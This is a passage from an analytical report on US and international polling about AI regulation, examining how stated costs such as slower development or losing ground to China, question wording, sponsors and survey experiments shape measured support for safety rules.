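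Many Europeans also want both a stronger European AI industry and regulation. The Brussels Times reports that 74% of respondents to the 2026 Eurobarometer survey wanted support for EU companies to develop European-owned AI tools, and the European Commission reports that 80% wanted careful regulation even if it constrained developers. Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz (2025), in *Europeans are embracing AI, but still want tighter regulations*, describe a YouGov survey in seven EU countries, where people tended to see European technology companies as competitive with American ones but inferior to Chinese ones. Spain had the joint highest share who thought Europe could compete with the United States (43%) and the highest share who put regulation first (73%). This may be because Spaniards worry less about how rules will affect an industry they think is doing well, although they were also among the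 most likely to think that Europe trailed China.

### How settled these beliefs are

About a third of Americans would not say which country was ahead in AI or how the United States was doing, though both questions are about the present. The effect of a law on AI in five years is harder to judge, and many people probably have no opinion about it until a pollster asks.

Research by the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, supports this suspicion. Its earlier work found that the public poorly understood what AI is and how it works. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people defined AI in their own words. Some described it as computation or something humans design, while others described an autonomous, sentient being. People who imagine AI as a computer program can picture a test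 that finds its faults, but it is much less clear how people who imagine a conscious being would expect a test to affect it.

The institute found that reading a short definition of AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data improved people's understanding. It also wrote messages explaining that AI trained on biased or incomplete data gives biased results, and that stricter rules on data could prevent harm. Someone who reasons this way has reason to expect a rule to make AI more accurate. In its first large experiment, the institute asked people whether they thought the government could reduce bias in AI and whether they supported various rules, but not whether the rules would slow or weaken AI. The only drawback it mentioned in the questions about rules was that some might raise taxes.

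If reading one sentence can change how people picture AI, their views on what a law would do to AI are probably no firmer. It would still be worth asking people directly whether they believe in the trade-off, but their answers could depend heavily on what they had just read. Many more people might say yes after several questions about China than after questions about faulty medical software.

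## Polls that state a cost and ask people to choose

Pollsters usually tell respondents that an AI law would or might slow progress, rather than asking whether it would, and have them choose between safety and speed. In the simple model of support, such a question roughly fixes the expected capability loss and tests whether people would give up the rule to avoid it. Most Americans apparently would not, but the size of the majority varies a lot between questions, and some widely quoted figures come from questions that mention no downside.

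In these polls, the stated downside is usually slower AI development, as in the 2025 question from Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) that Vigers and Lall describe. The two organisations ran another survey, of 3,152 adults, in June 2026, but Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) covers AI use, trust and training and has no new result for this question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 86% support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) describes a Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later. Harris surveyed 2,123 adults, according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly*.

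Other pollsters mention competition with other countries. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* describes two Change Research polls, one about American companies becoming less competitive and one about the lead over China. Fox News (2025) and Politico also asked about staying ahead. A later Fox News poll, described in Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), was about innovation in general. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) has the most detailed set of questions, two of which appear in the table.

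| Poll | Sample | Cost stated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | American companies less competitive globally | Majority for stricter rules |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | 2,123 adults | Delayed breakthroughs (or, for speed, mistakes) | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Gallup and SCSP, 2025 | US adults | Slower development of AI capabilities | 80% keep rules, 9% develop as fast as possible |
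| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | None, but the alternative offered a lead over China | 80% careful, 19% rapid |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Possible loss of the AI lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | None, but the alternative was promoting innovation | 80% protect the public, 19% promote innovation |
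| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: tests before release | 1,007 likely voters | Slower innovation and too much government control | 71% support, 13% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: shared international standards | Same voters | Slower progress while China continues without restrictions | 55% support, 26% oppose |
| Politico, September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | Slowing down and perhaps falling behind | Split |
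| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | Slower AI development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

The two Fox News results show how voters ranked priorities. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between rapid advancement to keep a lead over China and other nations, and careful development to address risks within the United States. It described the lead as a benefit of moving fast but didn't tell voters that careful development would lose it. Voters who thought the country could do both could therefore choose one without expecting to give up the other. In its May question, Fox News likewise asked whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first, without suggesting that one would damage the other.

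Gallup's and Fox's 80% results also differ in how many respondents didn't choose a side. In Gallup's poll, 11% were unsure, and supporters of rules outnumbered supporters of speed by about nine to one. In Fox's, only 1% didn't choose, and the ratio was about four to one. If all of Gallup's unsure respondents had chosen speed, its result would have been 80% to 20%, almost the same as Fox's.

### When people want the cost

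Quinnipiac also gave Americans four options for the pace of AI development. Thirty percent thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% thought they should slow down. In total, 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down, and 86% supported the safety standards. If everyone answered both questions, at least 63% wanted both (77 + 86 − 100), which is at least 73% of those who supported the standards.

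Slower development probably appealed to these people. Their w in the model is negative, so "even if it slows down AI development" was a second reason for them to say yes. The 86% is therefore a poor guide to how much capability Americans would sacrifice for safety, because most of the people in it weren't asked to give up anything they wanted.

On a question in the same poll that mentioned no cost, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who said it was very important. That is five points higher than the 86% who supported a legal requirement when the question mentioned a slowdown, but the slowdown may not explain the difference. It is easier to call guardrails important than to support a legal requirement, so support for the requirement might have been lower than 91% even if the question had not mentioned a slowdown.

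Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone, which it calls the gold standard. This method reaches people who would never join a web panel, but respondents have to give their answers to another person. The hand sanitiser study suggested that people make the responsible choice more often when someone is watching, so the interviewer's presence may have raised Quinnipiac's figures slightly compared with online polls.

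### Slower progress and losing to China

Support looks weakest when people are told that safety rules could mean losing ground to China. Gallup found a nine-to-one majority when the only stated drawback was slower development, while Politico's respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Goddard quotes Politico's finding that many Americans, particularly Trump voters, see serious risks in AI but also want to keep a lead over other countries.

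Change Research found a majority for stricter rules even if that meant losing the lead over China, so mentioning China does not always produce a split. Change Research offered stricter rules as the safety option, whereas Politico offered slowing down, which guarantees a loss of speed but doesn't necessarily involve rules. Swartz gives no percentages, so the Change Research majority could be narrow or overwhelming.

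Shared international standards got the lowest support of any safety proposal in the AI Policy Institute's survey, at 55%. Respondents read that such standards could slow progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions", which is close to a pure statement of the competitiveness belief. But they also read that foreign governments could gain influence over American companies, and some people dislike international agreements, so concern about competitiveness may not fully explain the low support. Balara reports that voters in the May Fox News poll split almost evenly on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries (51%) or act alone (49%), though that question did not mention losing to China.

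On average, Americans don't seem to value competition with China more than innovation. Ortutay and Sanders report that about half called promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. Particular groups may care much more about one than the other, and the two Fox News polls give slight evidence of this. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December, when the alternative was a lead over China, voters under 30 were more likely to choose caution than voters aged 65 and over. In May, when the alternative was innovation, the younger group was much less likely than the older group to choose safety (66% compared with 88%).

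The overall result was 80% to 19% both times, but the age difference reversed. Younger voters were three times as likely as the oldest voters to use AI every month, which might make them more reluctant to lose new products. Older voters may care more about beating China. The words "protecting public interests" may also have appealed less to younger voters for reasons unrelated to innovation. Age groups in a poll of 1,000 people are also small. Fox publishes results for groups as small as 100, and in a group that size a figure of 66% has a margin of error of about nine points.

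### Rules, pauses and bans

People who support safety rules often don't want to stop AI, and a poll with only two options can hide this. The AI Policy Institute showed voters three policies, two at a time, and asked them to choose. The first was no regulation of AI systems, with users responsible for any illegal activity. The second, guardrails, would require companies to build in safety and security measures against extreme risks. The third was a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

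| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Support for the same ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was guardrails. A voter who ranks guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation third could choose the ban in one pair and reject it in the other without changing their mind. If the same people answered all three questions, at least 42% of the sample chose the ban over no regulation but didn't choose it over guardrails.

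The institute found the same pattern when it asked about data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI. Voters preferred a local ban on new data centres to data centres without AI rules, by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails, support for the ban fell 19 points to 38%, and 47% chose the guardrails. Support fell by similar amounts among Democrats (63% to 44%), Republicans (49% to 29%) and independents (59% to 41%).

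The guardrails in the data-centre question included safety requirements, transparency rules and job protections such as worker retraining. Some voters may have accepted a data centre because of the job protections. The comparison also isn't quite a randomised experiment. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports using split samples for some topics, but the toplines list the three data-centre questions one after another, with no sign that different people answered them. A person who had just rejected data centres without rules would easily notice that the next question added rules.

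Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found a similar contrast. It tested two replies to an argument that cited competition with countries like China. The first called for building data centres in a way that protects consumers and the environment and makes technology companies pay their share, and it beat the argument by 44 points. The second called for slowing or stopping construction and won by only four points, although it also listed harms to health, household costs and the economy. People unwilling to give up competing with China could still want conditions on how companies compete.

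In Politico's September poll, 48% of Americans agreed that AI was advanced enough that its development should be paused outright, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). The alternative was that companies should keep building powerful AI for its potential benefits. Respondents who wanted development to continue under strict testing had to choose between two positions they didn't hold. Quinnipiac's poll in the same month offered four options, and 30% chose to stop development while a larger share chose to slow it down. We would expect this difference if some people choose a pause only because they aren't offered anything milder.

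### Eight questions about oversight

The AI Policy Institute reports that support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings. The table gives the opposing argument or attraction as it appeared in each question's full wording.

| Oversight option | Argument or attraction on the other side | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails over no regulation | None | 78% | 8% |
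| Bill requiring safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review over AI opportunity | Faster innovation, staying ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% |
| Review similar to that for new drugs, over light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower American innovation | 68% | 20% |
| Formal review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control | 65% | 19% |
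| Required over voluntary review | None | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led over company-led standards | Companies understand the technology best | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Government influence over companies, slower American AI development | 59% | 23% |

Support was not consistently lower when questions mentioned a drawback, although the question with the highest support mentioned none and the one with the lowest support mentioned slower development. Average support was 66% in the five questions that mentioned speed or innovation and 68% in the three that didn't. Two of those three had lower support than the bill requiring tests, even though respondents had just read that the bill would slow innovation.

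The alternative offered seems to matter more. Only 8% of voters chose no regulation, but 22% chose voluntary review and 24% chose company-led standards. Voluntary review still involves some checking, so a person who wanted only a little oversight could accept it. The 78% figure includes people who want strict rules and people who merely want more than nothing.

Support also varied with who would do the testing. It was 71% for the bill, which would have required companies to conduct the tests, and 59% when government experts would do so. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 72% of adults wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests, 48% wanted the government to, and 37% wanted each company to. Some of the opposition to government testing may therefore come from distrust of the government and have little to do with capability. Quinnipiac asked about independent standards, which avoided this problem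 and may partly explain its high figure.

The order of the questions may also have affected the results. If the toplines follow the order in which people answered, government testing was the first question about AI and came right after questions about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The bill came 20 questions later, after questions about losing control of AI, off switches for powerful systems, and bioweapons. Among Democrats, 56% supported government testing and 72% supported the bill, compared with 65% and 72% of Republicans. Democrats who had just been asked about Trump may have been reluctant to let his administration do the testing.

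### Data security, existing rules and costs without a size

Gallup asked about rules for "AI safety and data security" together. Someone worried about companies leaking their medical records could choose the rules without caring about dangerous AI, and many data rules have little effect on what a model can do. If Gallup had asked about the two kinds of rules separately, those for AI safety might have received less support, or might equally have received more, since few people object to either.

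Gallup also asked people to choose between maintaining rules and reducing them. The United States had no comprehensive AI safety law to maintain, but people tend to dislike losing protections they believe they already have. When asked in the same survey who should make AI rules, 54% said the US government should create rules for private companies, and 53% said companies should agree on shared rules. So at least 26% of adults wanted the government to maintain safety rules but did not say it should create them.

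The Axios Harris poll asked people whether they preferred AI made slowly and right the first time or AI made quickly with mistakes. Most people would prefer a product that works, whatever they think about speed. The question was also about how companies should behave, so some of the 77% who chose the slower approach may want companies to be patient without wanting a law that requires it. Support for the slower approach was highest among baby boomers (91%) and lowest among millennials (63%), with Gen X (77%) and Gen Z (74%) in between.

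None of the pollsters said how large the downside would be, and the two who mentioned falling behind or losing the lead didn't say how likely that was. A person with v = 1 and w = 0.5 might expect a rule to reduce risk by 0.3 and count the loss of the American lead as a capability loss of 1. A pollster tells her that the rule could make the country lose its lead. If she thinks the chance is 10%, her expected loss is 0.1 and her support is 0.3 − 0.05 = +0.25. If she thinks the chance is 80%, her expected loss is 0.8 and her support is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Her preferences are the same in both cases, but she opposes the rule in the second because she thinks the loss is more likely.

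A pollster could reduce this problem by asking different groups about a delay of one month, one year or five years, and finding the length at which most people stop supporting the rule. These questions would measure how much people mind a delay much better than a question that only says "even if it slows down".

### Differences between the parties

Democrats are usually more willing than Republicans to give something up for safety, but majorities of both parties chose the safety option in nearly every question with published figures. The first two rows of the table come from Gallup and Fox News, and the rest from the AI Policy Institute.

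| Safety option | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rules even if development slows | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| Protect the public over promoting innovation | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| Temporary ban over no regulation | 73% | 60% | 56% |
| Safety review over AI opportunity | 74% | 70% | 62% |
| Review like that for new drugs | 76% | 63% | 64% |
| Bill requiring tests before release | 72% | 69% | 72% |
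| Government testing for national security | 56% | 56% | 65% |
| Shared international standards | 55% | 60% | 49% |

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports a sample of 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. Allowing for the survey's weighting, a gap between the two parties has to reach nine or ten points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The six-point gap on international standards could easily be noise, but the 12-point gaps on safety review and drug-style review probably are not.

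Both of those questions set safety against helping American companies innovate. When the institute asked about a bill requiring tests, Republicans and Democrats agreed, even though opponents of the bill also said it would slow innovation. Unlike that question, the first two mentioned a dispute among officials or leaders of the executive branch, which may have helped people recognise their own side. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of national security testing, which the Trump administration was already arranging with AI companies.

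One poll suggests that mentioning Trump may increase Republican support for government testing of AI. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 77% of 750 Republican voters supported a plan, which the pollster said Trump was considering, for the government to test advanced AI before release. That is 12 points higher than Republican support for government testing in the AI Policy Institute's poll a month later. But respondents in ARI's poll heard no argument against the plan and had just answered a question about terrorists and foreign adversaries exploiting AI, either of which could also explain the gap.

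Politico's poll showed a wider partisan split. Landymore reports that 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 supported an outright pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. Trump voters still leaned slightly towards a pause, as 40% of them wanted to keep building powerful AI for its benefits.

Swartz reports that majorities of every party group supported stricter rules in March 2025, when the stated cost was less competitive companies. In April 2026, when the stated cost was the lead over China, he writes only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, which could mean that less than half wanted it. The mention of China may have put some Republicans off. Swartz notes that by then Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had argued that regulation would endanger the American lead, so Republicans may also have been following their party.

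### Who pays for the polls

Several of these polls come from organisations that want AI regulation. One of them, the AI Policy Institute, tends to present its results in a way that makes support look stronger and more uniform than it is. For example, its report says that voters choosing between guardrails, a ban and no regulation saw regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the toplines show that the 78% question contained no argument against guardrails.

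The report also puts the widest partisan gap in the study at 11 points, on export controls, but the toplines show gaps of 12 points on safety review and 17 on the choice between a ban and no regulation. A heading states that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but 61% of them chose government-led standards and 49% supported shared international standards.

These faults are in the summary, and they are easy to find because the institute published the full wording and results. The institute also reports that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers. This makes it less likely that the people in the institute's web panels were unusual, but it doesn't show that the questions were fair, because YouGov asked the same ones.

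Other sponsors have narrower interests. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll paid for by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations. The poll found that AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that America should lead China in technology. The coalition's members want to be paid when AI companies use their work, so they benefit if politicians believe that voters care more about protection than about China, and they benefit from pairing guardrails with copyright.

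Sponsors on the other side also make choices about wording. Caution is popular, and the think tank ITIF's British survey applied the idea to making new AI laws, while Fox News applied the word "careful" to developing AI. SCSP, Gallup's partner, works on American technological competitiveness and might have preferred to find more enthusiasm for speed.

Advocates' wording can't explain the whole majority for safety, because other pollsters found the highest support. Quinnipiac found 86% and Gallup 80%, both in questions that mentioned slower AI development. None of the eight oversight questions asked by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, exceeded 78%. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly ran the Fox News surveys.

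### Why separate polls can't show the effect of a cost

Differences in support between these polls do not measure the effect of each stated cost. In the Annenberg survey of summer 2026, which mentioned no cost, 68% said that the government had regulated AI too little. In Gallup's survey, 80% chose rules even if they slowed development. If the stated cost explained this difference, telling people about a slowdown would have raised support for regulation by 12 points, which is implausible.

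The polls differed in far more than the cost they stated. One question was about whether the government had done enough, and the other was about what it should do next. Some pollsters interviewed all adults, while others interviewed registered voters or likely voters. Some interviewed people by telephone and others recruited them online, and some made it easy to say "not sure".

The polls also span a year and a half in which the news about AI changed. Politico and Quinnipiac reported their results in September 2026, the same month that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Respondents who had heard about this might have thought a slowdown less damaging than Gallup's respondents did the year before, regardless of how the questions were worded.

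A pollster that reuses the same wording can get similar results. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports that earlier in 2026, respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81% to 6% in states with competitive Senate races and by 81% to 8% in toss-up House districts. The national result in June was 78% to 8%. The electorates differ, so even this comparison isn't a clean test of whether opinion was stable.

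To measure how a warning about China affects support for regulation, a pollster would have to ask a random half of the sample a question that includes the warning and ask the other half the same question without it. The two halves would differ in age, party and other traits only by chance, so a large gap in their answers would be due to the warning. In a sample of 1,000 people, a gap of less than about six points could still be due to chance.

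## Survey experiments that change the argument people hear

Researchers have run many survey experiments about AI, but hardly any have tested the argument that safety rules make AI less capable. Most have varied the purpose of a regulation, or how promising or dangerous AI sounds. They still give some idea of how much reading a few paragraphs can change people's support for rules, and how long the change lasts.

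### Choosing what a regulation is for

The seven-country conjoint experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg ran in December 2025 is the largest of these. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposed regulations, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. One pair looked like this:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
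| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

Each respondent chose one of two proposals and then rated both from 1 to 7. A single choice doesn't show why the respondent made it, because someone who picks Proposal 1 may care about safety, trust the government or dislike international rules. But a computer assigned the features at random, so over thousands of pairs the safety proposals came from governments as often as from firms, and were national as often as international. If people still chose them more often than innovation proposals, the proposals' purpose must have been the reason.

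People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44% of the time, which gives the 12-point preference for safety. This understates how often safety won when the two purposes competed. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice and each kind of proposal won half the time by definition. If s is the share of the remaining pairs that safety won, then

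0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × s = 0.56

and s is about 0.61. Safety therefore beat innovation by roughly 61 to 39. That is a clear win, but narrower than the 80 to 19 in the Fox News polls, where respondents had nothing else to weigh.

The ratings show a milder preference for safety. A safety purpose raised a proposal's rating by only 0.22 points on the seven-point scale. People also rated the innovation proposals above the midpoint, so they seem to have liked both kinds of regulation.

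The preference also varied a great deal between countries. The table shows it in percentage points, next to the share of respondents who failed a question that checked whether they were reading carefully.

| Country | Preference for safety over innovation | Failed the attention check |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 38% |
| Germany | 21.0 | 40% |
| United States | 16.8 | 44% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 29% |
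| Brazil | 9.3 | 42% |
| India | 3.0 | 53% |
| China | 1.3 | 31% |

In China the preference was too small to distinguish from chance. If people had no preference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time (p = 0.072), and researchers usually want less than 5%. India's result also narrowly missed that threshold. Both results met it when Lundgren and Tallberg removed the survey weights, which make some answers count more so that the sample resembles the population. In India, a few people with little education counted about 17 times as much as the average respondent, so the weighted estimate is noisy.

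Careless answering may have diluted the Indian result, but it can't explain the Chinese one, since Chinese respondents were among the most attentive. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth driven by technology. In the simple model of support, that would mean a higher w, which is how much a person minds losing capability. But Chinese respondents also agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.59 out of 7. They evidently want AI regulated and care little whether the regulation promotes safety or innovation. They may not see regulation and innovation as opposites.

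Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among elites. They compared 1,632 people who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. If the pattern is real, the people who write and lobby on AI policy may mind a loss of innovation more than voters do. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and it combines all seven countries. Nearly half of the Indian sample had a high income, compared with about one in seven in Britain and the United States, so many of the elites probably came from countries where the preference for safety was weak anyway.

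None of this measures the effect of believing in a trade-off, because each proposal had a single purpose and the design made people choose between safety and innovation. The experiment could have tested how much people mind slower innovation by adding a fourth feature, such as a delay of zero months, six months or two years in new AI products. To test the effect of believing that safety rules slow innovation, the researchers could have given a random half of the sample an argument for that claim before anyone made a choice.

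### Warning people about a race with China

One older experiment did randomise an argument about competition with China. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed Americans about AI, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the part on an arms race. Everyone read that leading analysts believed the United States and China were beginning to race each other to develop powerful AI for uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

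- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior national security official.
- The war-risk article warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

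Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The examples of cooperation included common safety standards, so the second statement is fairly close to a safety rule that would weaken the country's competitive position.

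Of the three articles, only the war-risk one had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist article, the closest to the argument opponents of AI rules now make, didn't noticeably raise support for military investment or lower support for cooperation.

The null result for the nationalist article does not show that mentioning China has no effect. People in the comparison group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so they may already have been thinking about falling behind. The experiment tested only whether the extra article had any further effect. It also concerned weapons and diplomacy, so the result may not apply to rules for other kinds of AI. Someone might support funding military AI and still want strict tests for a chatbot.

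The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Among those who agreed that the United States should cooperate with China, 29% also wanted more military investment. Respondents evidently did not think they had to choose between accepting limits and keeping up with a rival, even though each statement mentioned a drawback that was a reason to support the other.

People who read the war-risk article were more likely to treat the two as alternatives, and they leaned towards cooperation. So an argument can make people see a conflict they hadn't seen before, but they may then choose the side the speaker wanted them to give up. An opponent of AI rules who persuades voters that America can't have both safety and the lead risks having them choose safety.

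### Asking the same people twice

A survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling organisation, found a far larger shift. At first, 19% of Americans preferred policies that allow rapid AI development and 66% preferred policies that limit it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible and 50% wanted limits.

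This is the only result here in which an argument about China comes close to ending a majority for restraint. But everyone heard the argument, so there is no comparison group. Some people may have changed their answer because they were asked the same thing again right after a question about the Chinese Communist Party, and thought the pollster expected a different reply. The wording of the options may also have changed. The organisation's summary describes the first version as allowing rapid development and the second as enabling Americans to develop AI quickly, which sounds more patriotic.

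A control group would have solved most of this. Its members would answer the same questions twice, with something unrelated to China in between, and the pollster would subtract their change from the change in the main group:

effect of the China argument = (33 − 19) − change in the control group

Without knowing how support for speed changed in the control group, readers can't tell whether the argument's effect was larger or smaller than 14 points. The argument would account for nine points if support had risen by five in the control group, or 16 if it had fallen by two.

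Even at face value, the argument failed to persuade many people who accepted its premise. In the same survey, 43% agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. Only 33% then wanted the fastest development, so at least 10% of the sample agreed about the risk but did not want the fastest development.

The survey included no reply to the China argument. A supporter of rules might have answered that limits could apply only to a few dangerous systems, or that stolen American models help China more than safety tests do. Outside a survey, voters would usually hear a reply like these. The organisation says the data show how the threat of China can "soften support for restrictions", which fairly describes what happened when respondents heard only one side.

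### Praising AI instead of criticising the rules

Opponents of regulation can also describe AI's benefits and leave listeners to infer what regulation might take away. Two recent experiments with control groups tested messages about AI's benefits.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI could save energy, and two read that it consumes huge amounts. Within each pair, one group got the information from a scientist and the other from a journalist. The fifth group, the control, read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive), and their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies on a similar scale.

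| Message | Change in belief that AI helps the environment | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.5 | −4.2 |
| AI consumes energy | −29.4 | +5.4 |

The messages changed people's beliefs about AI a lot but their support for regulation only slightly. For every ten points the positive message improved people's view of AI, support for regulation fell by about two. The negative message had the opposite effect, in nearly the same ratio. Support averaged about 42 in the control group, so even people who had just read about AI's benefits still clearly favored regulation.

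The effects on support for regulation are also uncertain. The paper's abstract reports that positive messages lowered support, but that result had a p-value of 0.069, which missed the researchers' own threshold for significance. The negative message's effect met the threshold, with a p-value of 0.027. Both tests were one-sided, meaning they counted only changes in the direction the researchers had predicted. This was legitimate because the researchers had registered their predictions beforehand, but the more usual two-sided test would double the p-values, and neither result would be significant.

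It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. The positive message had one large effect on policy views, raising support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. People who learn that a technology is useful may want the government to pay for it without wanting fewer rules on the companies that make it.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on jobs and the economy, conducted in October and early November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most participants read a three-paragraph statement by an imaginary politician, while a control group read no statement. An optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation to stay at the cutting edge of technology. A pessimistic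 one predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. A balanced one called the future uncertain, gave both sets of predictions, and promised both to promote AI and automation and to protect workers.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign a petition about it. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% said they would sign. The table shows how the statements changed those figures, in percentage points.

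| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The optimistic statement connects AI to national progress, so it is closer to the case against AI rules than the energy messages are. It lowered the demand for intervention from 64% to about 61%. In both experiments, bad news about AI changed people's views more than good news did, which makes it easier to raise support for rules than to lower it.

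However, "intervene" could include subsidising AI as well as restricting it. When participants chose from a list of specific policies, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies. An optimistic statement can therefore reduce support for government intervention in general while slightly increasing support for stricter rules. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which people who expect more from AI want less regulation.

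Battiston and colleagues asked why AI had not divided voters as immigration or trade had. They found that the statements mostly affected people who had held the opposite view. The optimistic statement reduced the demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic and balanced statements raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. Hearing a politician talk about AI made people's views more moderate and made some of them less willing to sign anything. A party that wants to mobilise its supporters gains little from that, which may be why parties in all three countries said so little about AI at the time.

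### Hearing both sides

Opponents' warnings about lost innovation usually draw a quick reply, so it would be useful to know how much of their effect remains afterward. There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compares people given the innovation or China argument alone, people given the same argument with a rebuttal, and people given neither.

The balanced statement is a rough substitute. It contained the promises of productivity from the optimistic statement and the warnings about jobs from the pessimistic one. The two effects seem simply to have added up:

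−2.6 + 6.7 = +4.1

which is almost exactly the +4.0 that Battiston and colleagues observed. On this evidence, people who hear two opposing arguments don't ignore both or cling to whichever they liked already. They end up roughly where the sum of the two would put them, and since the warning was stronger than the promise, they ended up wanting more intervention than people who had heard nothing. The match could be a coincidence, because each figure has a margin of error of a couple of points.

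Everyone in the Program for Public Consultation's survey read both the innovation argument and the opposing one, so the results don't show how much, if at all, the innovation argument changed support for government tests. They do show that support was still high, at 79%, after people read a strong version of the argument, since experts from both sides had reviewed the text.

A proper rebuttal test would need at least two kinds of reply. One denies that the rule reduces capability ("testing won't slow anything down"), and the other accepts the loss but says that safety is worth it. In the model of support, the first reply lowers the expected capability loss, while the second tries to lower w or raise v, the value a person puts on reducing risk. If only the first reply restored support, that would suggest that the belief in a capability loss had lowered it. If both worked equally well, the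 original argument may have worked by making people think about innovation, without changing what they believed about the rule.

### How large an effect to expect, and for how long

In the two experiments that properly randomised messages favouring AI, those messages lowered support for intervention or regulation slightly, by 2.6 percentage points in one and about four points on a 200-point scale in the other. An effect of that size would not overturn any of the large majorities in American polls. Even the least popular of the AI Policy Institute's eight oversight options would still have 56% support.

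The innovation argument might be more persuasive than these messages because it is a direct objection to the rule. A voter who hears that AI will cure diseases still has to infer that a testing law would hinder that, and many probably don't. But the innovation argument might also be less persuasive, because so many people want AI to slow down.

The one study that checked whether the effects on policy preferences lasted found no sign that they did. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no significant difference between the groups in demand for intervention (p = 0.80). With around 750 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of about five points. The follow-up would probably have detected the original nine-point gap between the optimistic and pessimistic groups if it had fully persisted, but it could easily have missed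 a remaining gap of two or three points. In the meantime, Donald Trump had also won the US election and the German government had collapsed, which gave people other things to think about.

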